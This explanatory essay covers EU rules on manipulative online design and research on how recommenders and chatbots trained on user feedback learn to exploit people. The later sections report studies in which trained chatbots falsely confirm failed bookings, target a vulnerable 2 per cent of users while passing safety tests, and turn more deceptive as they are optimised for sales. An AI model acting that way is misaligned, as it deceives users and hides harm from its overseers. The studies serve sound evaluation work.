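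The proposed ban would remove the need to wait for a decision, but a court would have to know what an undistorted preference is. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. On that definition, a music app that teaches people to enjoy jazz changes their preferences. The words "purposefully" and "materially" wouldn't exclude the app if it was designed to broaden people's taste, so whether the ban covered it would depend on the meaning of "manipulate or distort". A court would then have to decide whether the new taste was a distortion. Consumer law avoids this kind of problem by imagining an average consumer, but it is difficult to say what an average consumer ought to like.

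### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein has proposed a more general protection, a right not to be manipulated, in his 2025 book and in an earlier paper, *Manipulation as Theft*. He thinks people with different moral views can accept it as a moral right. Kantians can say that manipulation insults people's dignity, and people who care mainly about welfare can say that it replaces a person's choice with that of an outsider, who usually knows less about the person's life. The right would protect people against governments as well as companies.

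He is more cautious about making it a legal right, because a general ban would be vague and could cover too much. The law does not prohibit most lies or unkindness. He suggests starting with particular practices in which manipulation resembles theft because it takes people's money without their real agreement.

The comparison with theft would cover losses too small to meet the harm threshold, because stealing nine euros is still theft. It fits the insurance box well if most of the people who paid never meant to buy a policy, and a court would mainly have to decide whether they agreed, as in the Prime case. It fits the room count much less well, because a traveller hurried into booking a decent room at a fair price has lost the chance to compare hotels but agreed to buy the room.

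## Lists of banned designs and the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law has long started with particular practices, as Sunstein suggests. Alongside its general tests, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a blacklist, which originally named 31 practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time, in order to rush people into a decision. An authority doesn't have to show that such a claim would distort an average consumer's choice.

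Lawyers call a specific ban of this kind a rule, and a general test such as "material distortion" a standard. Legislators decide in advance what a rule forbids, but leave judges to decide afterwards what a standard forbids. Rules are cheaper to enforce and easier to obey, but they catch some harmless cases and miss harmful ones that legislators didn't foresee. For example, an official can prove a breach of a ban on pre-ticked extras with a screenshot, but the ban also applies to a site where nearly all customers would have chosen the extra anyway.

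### What the Commission proposed

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a longer list in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would repeal the directive and move its contents, including the old blacklist, into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add a chapter on digital practices.

The general ban in Article 10(1) would stop traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. Article 10(2) refers to a new Part III of Annex I, which lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. There are ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). They include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).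 Under Article 10(3) the Commission could add designs or modify the entries by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block but don't have to approve.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, but only for infringements that are widespread across the EU. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this enforcement role is an important reason for replacing the directive, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned. For a travel company that earns 2 billion euros worldwide, 300 million of it in those countries, the Commission's maximum would be 120 million euros, while a national maximum could be as low as 12 million.

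None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert reactions, mention a timetable under which the whole act would bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

### What is wrong with each design

The designs that the proposal targets are objectionable for different reasons, and some of them have rules of their own outside the blacklist.

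| Fault | Design | Treatment in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| False cue | Untrue low-stock claim | Blacklist |
| Default | Pre-ticked extra | Blacklist |
| Default | Free trial that turns into a paid subscription | Separate rule requiring active acceptance |
| Pressure | Nagging pop-up | Blacklist |
| Obstruction | Subscription that is hard to cancel | Separate rule requiring online cancellation in a few clicks |

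A false low-stock claim is a lie, so we don't need the bias criterion to explain what is wrong with it. The ban doesn't cover true counts, even when a system shows them selectively. It may also be hard to enforce without a company's stock records, since Mathur and colleagues could show deception in very few of the low-stock messages they found.

The pre-ticked box fits the bias criterion much better. Nobody has lied, the box is visible, and one click unticks it, so any objection has to rest on people's tendency to leave it alone. But the ban would apply whether they leave it out of inertia or because they reasonably take it as advice. An authority would not have to establish which, or how many travellers wanted the insurance. Travellers can already reclaim such charges under EU law, though few will bother for nine euros. If the box were on the blacklist, an authority could act even if nobody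 had asked for a refund. Member states could also set stricter rules for insurance, because the proposal keeps the directive's exception for financial services.

Nagging can work without any error by the person who gives in, as when a teenager keeps asking for a phone. The ban on nagging makes sense because the company created the nuisance that the customer gives in to escape. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), the Commission also consulted the public on confirm-shaming, which means wording a refusal so that people feel guilty or foolish for choosing it. This is also a kind of pressure.

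Obstruction exploits a cognitive bias only in some cases. Suppose cancelling a subscription takes an hour, which the customer values at 15 euros, and the subscription costs 9 euros a month. If only one month remains, it is rational to let it run. If the subscription renews indefinitely, a patient person would cancel today, because 15 euros once is less than 9 euros every month. Someone who keeps putting it off is probably showing present bias. The bias criterion therefore explains why obstruction is so profitable for subscriptions, but the company has made leaving needlessly difficult in both cases.

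### Loot boxes

A loot box is a package in a video game that players buy without knowing what is inside. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026) reports that the proposal calls loot boxes, roughly, "paid variable reward systems". The term is unusual because it refers to the schedule of rewards and not just something on the screen. Article 15 would ban the sale of loot boxes to minors. For everyone else, companies would have to disclose the possible contents and the odds of getting them, and let players turn the boxes off.

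Disclosing the odds helps players who had them wrong. Suppose a loot box costs 3 euros and has a 1 per cent chance of containing the item a player wants. On average it takes 100 boxes, or 300 euros, to get one. But the chance of not getting the item in 100 boxes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which is higher than most players would guess. Disclosure does much less for someone who knows the odds and keeps buying.

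Meineck objects that the proposal protects some adults who are vulnerable, for example because of disability or a recent misfortune, against personalised prices but not against loot boxes. The difference is hard to justify, since a person who can't stop buying loot boxes may lose far more than one who pays too much for a taxi. But even a complete ban would need enforcement. Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal in 2018, and four years later the researcher Leon Xiao found random paid rewards in 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there.

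### The right to switch features off

Services would also have to let people disable features that encourage compulsive use. According to Stanciuc, this duty covers features designed to encourage such use and features that could reasonably be foreseen to do so. A company therefore couldn't avoid the duty by pointing out that an optimiser had created the feature. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, lists endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, daily streaks and misleading push notifications, and the Commission could extend this list too.

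The booking assistant's price alerts are not misleading, so they would count only if compulsive checking was foreseeable. If they did count, the traveller could turn them off. The proposal would also write into law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, an interpretation that so far appears only in the Commission's guidance. That would make it easier to challenge the alerts under the general tests.

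The features would stay on until someone turned them off, and the evidence on defaults suggests that many people won't, including some who would prefer to be without the features. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, wants them off by default. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replies that many adults like some of them, such as streaks for exercise or language learning, and that the option to turn them off must be "very visible". The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak expects the result to be another cookie banner, with people having to accept or reject a set of features whenever they open an app.

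Leaving the features on by default benefits the company because people tend not to change settings, turning them off ignores people who enjoy them, and repeatedly asking everyone trains people to click without reading. A single phone setting that every app had to respect would avoid most of these requests, though somebody would still have to choose its default.

### Cases already under way

The Commission is already using the Digital Services Act against addictive design. These cases rest mainly on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and on the protection of minors. They involve no ban on particular features. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the Act. It pointed to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and argued that constantly rewarding users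 with new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling. A company can respond to a preliminary finding, and the Commission can fine it only after a final decision. In early November the Commission criticised TikTok's recommender system again, as Ströbele Romero reports.

The Commission opened a case against Meta in May 2024, partly over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. According to Stanciuc, the Commission was also examining Snapchat's design when it published the Digital Fairness Act.

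These cases treat infinite scroll as a risk without relying on the theory that unpredictable rewards are especially compelling. The clearest example of the Commission acting without that theory is an earlier case about TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points, exchangeable for vouchers, for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. Users knew what they would get, but the Commission still suspected that the scheme was addictive, and in August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. Not relying on the theory seems sensible, given how little evidence there is outside the laboratory that the irregular timing of rewards matters on its own.

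Where the two laws overlap, the Digital Services Act would take precedence over the Digital Fairness Act. The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act may therefore matter most for services too small to have the large platforms' duties, probably including most booking sites.

### Is a longer list needed?

BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) because it would bring "clearer guardrails". Its earlier *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) estimated that unfair digital practices cause at least 7.9 billion euros of financial harm a year.

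According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm a year, including the value of lost time. *Digitale Fairness* (Seyfferth, 2026) gives the Commission's estimate of the cost to businesses as 678 million euros a year. If both estimates are right, preventing 5 per cent of that harm would be enough to cover the cost. The harm estimate is much less certain than the cost estimate, because it depends on how one values an hour of someone's time and on how many people would use the off switch.

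Business groups have long argued that authorities should enforce existing law before anyone adds to it, and some evidence supports them. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), a court in Bamberg used existing law in February 2025 against framing, nagging and a misleadingly labelled refusal button. The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law also concluded that the existing directives were still relevant and necessary. A joint industry letter published by DigitalEurope (2026), which represents technology companies, adds that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board found the evidence for the act insufficiently robust. But the board gave that opinion in October 2024 and was assessing the earlier review, so the opinion doesn't cover the evidence for the 2026 proposal.

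The 2024 review also found gaps and legal uncertainty. A 2022 study for the Commission had found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps. That could mean the law is too weak, that authorities don't enforce it, or that the study counted designs few people would want to ban. On the day of the proposal, the German retail federation HDE and the digital industry association Bitkom criticised the added requirements, according to Retail-News' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Their worry about paperwork is reasonable, but a company should find it easier to follow a ban on pre-ticked boxes than to guess what a court will think impairs a free choice.

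Digital-rights groups mostly think the proposal does too little. Domínguez de Olazábal, of European Digital Rights, welcomes much of it but thinks it leaves users with too much of the work. She also argues that practices that harm everyone should be illegal for everyone, because special rules for minors give companies a reason to check people's ages. EFF's *Digital Fairness in the EU*, written before the proposal, likewise opposes age-verification mandates and asks legislators to address the causes of the harm.

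In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the act's title a misnomer, because the act would also govern commercial practices in shops. They welcome the Commission's power to update the blacklist but object that it covers only the digital part, so only the legislature could ban a new trick used in shops. The power may also be unlawful, because the EU treaties let the Commission change only the non-essential elements of a law by delegated act, and a total ban on a design might count as essential.

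### Tactics that nobody has listed

Under the proposal, a free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer actively accepted. Busch and colleagues point out that this would not apply to a trial that costs one euro. A company could avoid the rule by charging one euro, and might earn a little more.

An optimiser could find gaps like this without anyone looking for them. Suppose the booking assistant works entirely through conversation. It writes, "I've included cancellation cover, as most guests do. Shall I take payment?" A traveller who says yes has bought insurance by not objecting. A blacklist that bans only pre-ticked boxes would allow this message, but one that bans adding any charge the customer has to remove would not. Entries that describe what a design does will therefore stay effective longer than entries that describe how it looks.

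Other messages are harder to describe in advance. Suppose the traveller has mentioned that their mother is ill, and the assistant asks whether they would like cancellation insurance. The question could be very useful, or it could be there because the mention of illness makes people anxious and anxious people buy insurance. A ban on bringing up illness would also stop the good advice, and no short description separates the two cases.

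The general ban in Article 10(1) is meant to cover designs the list leaves out. But it depends on the word "manipulate", which also appears in the proposal's definition of a dark pattern as an interface designed to deceive or manipulate. Article 29 would also ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital chapter, which would help against a company that hides the off switch but less against a tactic that was never on the list. Delegated acts take at least months, and the assistant may be using different wording by then.

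A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), published before the proposal, instead recommended widening the directive's idea of professional diligence so that exploiting a customer's "digital vulnerability" would be a breach. This could cover the message about the traveller's mother even if nobody had described it beforehand. It is closer to the bias criterion and has the same drawback, because an authority would have to prove that the assistant was exploiting a worry rather than responding to it. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal bans only advertising that targets minors or uses sensitive data such as health records.

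The proposal does deal with AI in one respect, through rules on AI shopping agents that are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Busch, a professor of European business law, praises these rules. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the act would protect people well enough when such agents are involved. An agent that shops for the traveller might untick every box and ignore the room count, but the company would then have a reason to make its assistant learn what sways the agent.

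A list can still help the company that trains the assistant. The company can easily penalise the assistant for adding a charge that the traveller didn't ask for, whereas manipulation is hard to penalise when nobody agrees on what it is. But the assistant might then learn to use unlisted wording that sells almost as much insurance.

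## How a system trained on human responses comes to use biases

A booking assistant can learn to write "I've included cancellation cover, as most guests do" through many rounds of training, even if nobody at the company thought of that sentence. In each round, the assistant does something, such as showing a notice about the rooms left, and the company's software logs a reward of 1 if the traveller books and 0 if not. An update then makes the assistant more likely to do whatever preceded the rewards.

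### The notice that teaches itself

Suppose the chance that a traveller books a room depends on two numbers. The value v measures how good the room is for the traveller compared with not booking, and the pull c measures how strongly the notice "only 2 rooms left" pushes people towards booking. The logistic function turns their sum into a probability:

P(book) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(v + c))

When the sum is zero, 50 per cent of travellers book. If v is −1, 27 per cent book without the notice. A notice with a pull of 1.5 raises the sum to 0.5, and 62 per cent book.

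The assistant cannot improve the hotel, so it can only vary whether it shows the notice. Suppose it starts by showing the notice in half of 1,000 conversations. The 500 travellers who see it make about 311 bookings, and the other 500 make about 134. The company then retrains the assistant to imitate the conversations that ended in a booking. Since 70 per cent of those contained the notice, the assistant now shows it 70 per cent of the time. After a second round it shows the notice 84 per cent of the time, and after five rounds more than 98 per cent.

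Bookings alone don't show whether travellers responded to a strong cue or a better hotel. With no notice, 62 per cent of travellers would also book a room with a value of 0.5, because the probability depends only on the sum of the room's value and the notice's effect.

The notice and the better hotel produce the same sales but leave travellers in very different positions. On the usual economic reading of the formula, v is what the room is worth to a typical traveller, individuals vary around it, and people book when their own total is above zero. Without the notice, the mediocre room gives travellers an average gain of 0.31 units. Adding the notice cuts this to 0.04, because 35 in every 100 travellers now book a room that is worth less to them than not booking. The better hotel gives an average gain of 0.97.

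This calculation assumes that the notice gives travellers no useful information. If low stock is a sign of quality, part of the notice's effect belongs in v, and the sales log can't show that either. In effect, training compares travellers who saw the notice with those who didn't, but it uses the result only to decide what to show more often.

The notice still increases bookings when the assistant gets better at finding hotels. If the assistant learns to find a hotel with a value of 0, half of travellers will book without the notice and 82 per cent will book with it, so the highest-scoring assistant both finds good hotels and hurries people.

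According to Carroll and colleagues (2023), this kind of incentive exists if the system's actions can affect its reward through the person's state, such as their beliefs or habits. A system may still fail to act on the incentive, for example because it has too little data or never tries the relevant action. The incentive also depends on the period over which the company scores the assistant. Hurrying a traveller takes one conversation, but getting them into the habit of checking price alerts takes weeks. An assistant therefore has little incentive to build the habit unless its score covers a longer period, such as a year's visits.

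### Long sessions and happy users

The company in the toy model cares only about bookings. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a similar problem arises when a platform sincerely wants its users to be happy, because it has to infer their happiness from their behaviour.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive side and a reflective side and looks at one item after another, such as videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to continue. They call p the "moreishness" of the content, by analogy with potato chips.

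The reflective side gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else. The reflective side therefore wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, but the impulsive side adds another p ÷ (1 − p). The average net benefit of a visit is:

(v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

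The reflective side knows that it will overstay, so it stays off the platform if this figure is negative. The table shows the results for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

As the platform makes its content harder to stop consuming, sessions get longer and users get less out of them, until they suddenly quit. Sessions are longest at the point where the benefit reaches zero. A platform that tested different mixtures of content and kept whichever held people longest would end up at that point, while its operators believed they were giving people what they wanted.

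Sessions can also lengthen because q has risen, meaning people stay interested for longer and benefit more. A platform can't tell this apart from greater moreishness by session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it either is more moreish or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of instructional videos where a short one would do. If none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best thing a platform can do for its users.

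One remedy is to ask users how many videos they meant to watch. If they say five and the log records nine, the four extra videos imply that p, the chance of continuing after each video once they meant to stop, is 0.8. Platforms would still have to be careful how they used the answer, since they could eliminate regret by making an app that nobody opens.

The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would object, since this is close to the idea of an inner rational agent that they criticise. Their objection has less force when users say that they stayed too long. The model is also purely theoretical and does not estimate how much of the viewing time on any real platform is unwanted.

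### Penalising a recommender for changing tastes

The users in that model have fixed preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) studied recommenders that change users' preferences, and tried to measure the change before deployment. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, to estimate each user's current preferences and predict the next choice from them. A developer can feed these predictions back in as if they were real choices, and so simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

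Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose real preferences they knew. They built the simulation so that people with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. They then scored each recommender's choices by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if shown random items.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
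|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with all three scores in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scored best on engagement by drawing users' tastes towards one region, where they ended up with items they would originally have found worthless. Even the recommender that looked only one step ahead moved users in the same direction, though less strongly. Rewarding the system on all three scores largely prevented the shift. This reward also worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on the simulated users that their network had learned from the records, as a real company would have to do.

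Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30 per cent, and few companies would accept that voluntarily. They also designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would raise engagement, which means the results can't show how often real recommenders do this. The penalty wouldn't remove the room count from the booking assistant, because the notice adds a pull on top of v without changing it. A traveller's preferences can therefore be the same before and after the booking.

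### An adversary trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested a system of this kind on real people. Training it directly on people would have taken too long, so they first trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in a simple task. They trained a second system, the adversary, to steer this network towards a chosen target, and then tested the adversary on new participants.

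In one task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if their choice earned a reward. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole task, so neither side was better overall. The 157 participants still chose the adversary's target side 70 per cent of the time.

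Simulations showed how the adversary did this. It put rewards on the target side when the person was likely to choose that side, and used up the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it. Without having been told about schedules of reinforcement, it began with a run of rewards on the target side and then rewarded that side only occasionally, which was enough to keep people choosing it.

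A second task asked people to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and to hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people's attention had begun to slip, and the average number of errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7. The adversary received no information about individual participants, so its advantage came entirely from what people have in common.

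The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units and could send some of them to the adversary. The amount sent was tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, also began by building trust, and then kept its repayments in proportion.

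The researchers gave each adversary its goal, so the manipulation was intended. But the adversaries learned tactics that worked from records of ordinary behaviour, without being given a list of biases. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses the adversaries used are generalised versions of the familiar biases, but leave the connection for later research.

The choice between the squares is a doubtful case of bias. The participants saw the target side give rewards more often and mostly chose it, which is sensible when you see only the result of your own choice. The adversary made their experience a misleading sample of what each side offered. This fits the revised criterion, under which the wrong lies in corrupting a cue, better than the original one.

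George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, have since analysed the same two kinds of task, choosing between options and holding back a response, using very small networks because these are easier to interpret. They conclude that the adversary gradually reshapes the pattern that people's choices settle into. How far someone will shift is partly predictable from their behaviour beforehand (a correlation of −0.60), and the 36 per cent who resisted were nearly indifferent between the options at the start. George and colleagues propose that auditors use this predictability to detect steering in a company's behavioural logs and to identify the people most at risk, though a company could also use it to choose its targets.

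### Language models trained for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a chatbot on user ratings, with other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their settings. In each round, they trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then had it talk to more users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

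One setting was a booking assistant. A user asks it to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users give poor ratings when they hear about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to keep asking for details as though nothing had happened. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip.

In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2 per cent were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The trained chatbot identified these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

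A version of the toy model shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose the room count has a pull of 1.5 on 2 per cent of travellers, but annoys the rest so much that its pull on them is −1.5. Showing it to everybody would cut the booking rate from 26.9 per cent to about 9, while showing it only to the susceptible travellers would raise the rate to 27.6. A company that watched only its average booking rate would hardly notice that increase, although bookings among the susceptible travellers had more than doubled.

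The usual precautions worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the material, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Those tests, which measured flattery and toxic language, showed no difference for the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting this stopped the lying, but the chatbot then relied on steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect, because training favoured the most rewarded tactic that the filter had not blocked.

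Having the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying didn't help either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being.

Only some of this behaviour exploits biases. Users who reward encouragement may be showing present bias. But a perfectly rational user who couldn't see the failed booking would also have rated a false confirmation highly. The training rewarded whatever got approval, whether the approval came from a bias or from missing information.

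Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no real users and that the simulated ratings were unrealistic in some settings. They point to a user study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which models trained on people's ratings got better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

### Rewarding what persuades

More recently, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for sales and votes from simulated audiences. Training that raised sales by 6.3 per cent also produced a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Deception increased even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. These measures concern deception, so they don't show whether the models also relied more on biases.

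In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three open models argue for false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. The models used eleven persuasion strategies, including scarcity, authority, flattery, repetition, framing and fluency. The same model played both persuader and listener. For each claim, the researchers recorded which strategies changed the listener's answer, then trained the persuader to prefer those to the ones that failed.

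After this training, the models' mix of strategies changed when they were free to choose. One model, Falcon, used flattery, which generally worked badly, in 566 of 1,919 messages before training and 343 afterwards, while its use of framing rose from 229 messages to 343. Scarcity remained rare. Another model, LLaMA, went from 8 scarcity messages to 22, although it had persuaded 42 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to use scarcity, compared with 29 per cent without instructions.

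Persuasion improved less than the shift in tactics might suggest. When the models chose their own strategies, LLaMA and Falcon each improved by less than two percentage points, and the third model, Qwen, fell from 44 to 41 per cent. The listeners were also language models, so the results may not carry over to people. Still, the experiment shows the update step acting on named strategies, because those that had failed with the listener became less common.

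Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about people in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They took a small Llama model with most of its refusals removed and trained it in stages. The first stage used web pages about conspiracy theories to stop the model refusing requests to be persuasive. In the next, supervised training, it learned to imitate persuasive arguments. In the last, preference optimisation, it learned to favour the arguments that had changed people's minds most over others on the same claim that had changed them less.

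The researchers then randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. The models tailored their texts to each reader's profile. The table gives the average change in readers' positions.

| Source of the text | Average change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| Plus supervised training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
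| Plus preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Supervised training made the texts clearly more persuasive (d = 0.30). Preference optimisation, the stage most like the booking assistant's training, added almost nothing (d = 0.03). Dalmiere and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove preference optimisation has no effect. They drew the examples for it from the same data as the supervised stage, so the model may have had little left to learn. They also measured people's positions immediately after reading, so the changes may not have lasted.

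In their larger political experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues did find gains from optimising for persuasion. One method generated several replies and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. The gains came largely from packing replies with factual claims, and the more persuasive systems were also less accurate. For political arguments, then, optimisation mostly favoured giving information, some of it false, and a theory of biases would have explained the systems' behaviour poorly.

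Compared with a system trained on a fixed set of arguments, a booking assistant has fewer facts to offer but much richer feedback to learn from. Each conversation either ends in a booking or doesn't, and the company can retrain the assistant on thousands of new conversations a day. That is enough data to find out which travellers a notice works on, even if it works on only a few.

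## Finding bias-exploiting tactics in what AI systems say

A company that has trained its booking assistant on thousands of conversations may not know which tactics the assistant has learned. The simplest way to find out is to read its replies. Researchers list manipulative tactics, collect a system's replies and count how often each tactic appears. The count measures propensity, which is how often the system uses manipulative cues, but not efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with it.

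### Drawing up the list

Several later studies build on a list of six mechanisms compiled by El-Sayed and colleagues. The team reviewed research from fields such as psychology, political science and human-computer interaction, held workshops with academics, and kept the mechanisms with clear links to persuasion. They ranked the six by how likely each is to damage a person's decision-making, whatever the person decides.

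| Mechanism | Examples in a model's output | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, pressure to conform, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Simulated feelings, a human name | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, anchors, decoys, selective facts | Intermediate |
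| Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views or personality | Lower |

Personalisation comes last because tailoring a sound argument to a particular person does no harm in itself, although it can make fearmongering more effective. The techniques that behavioural economists have studied most all fall under the choice environment, including anchoring, in which the first figure people see shifts their later estimates towards it. El-Sayed and colleagues rate that mechanism as an intermediate risk because every conversation has to arrange information somehow, and only some arrangements are manipulative.

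The list has no separate entry for scarcity or unpredictable rewards, so a researcher who used it to check the booking assistant could miss both the room count and the price alerts. El-Sayed and colleagues call their list a starting point and think a complete one is infeasible. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) uses a different list, which sorts chatbots' dark patterns into eleven types. One type is "interaction padding", or prolonging a conversation unnecessarily, so a chatbot that pads its answers would look worse on that list than on the one above.

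### DarkBench and newer tests

For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and tested them on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, which produced 9,240 responses. They used language models as judges, a common method in this field, rather than reading every response themselves. A judge receives a description of the tactic and the response, and labels whether the tactic is present.

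| Pattern | What counts | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning when summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation or advice on crime, for example | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its maker's products | 29% |
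| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average was 48 per cent, and individual models ranged from 30 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 61 per cent (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B). The prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so ordinary users would probably see it less often.

The average also depends on the choice of categories. Sneaking is misrepresentation, and a model that writes misinformation on request helps its user mislead other people. Without those two categories, the average falls to 38.5 per cent. Sycophancy was the rarest category, though it has one of the clearest links to a cognitive bias, since people tend to favour what they already believe. Kran and colleagues chose their categories mainly by asking what would benefit a company that sells chatbot subscriptions. They acknowledge that chatbots built for other purposes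 might use other tactics, such as nagging.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 scenarios. Each model received an objective that the user couldn't see and then talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of fifteen manipulation strategies. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it is about as capable, so manipulation doesn't simply increase with ability. Two of the strategies, "fact denial" and "doubling down", never appeared. Yue and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises such blatant tactics and leaves subtler ones such as obfuscation.

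### The Google DeepMind experiments

Tests with simulated users can't show whether the tactics work on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people (propensity) and how well it succeeded (efficacy). It reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

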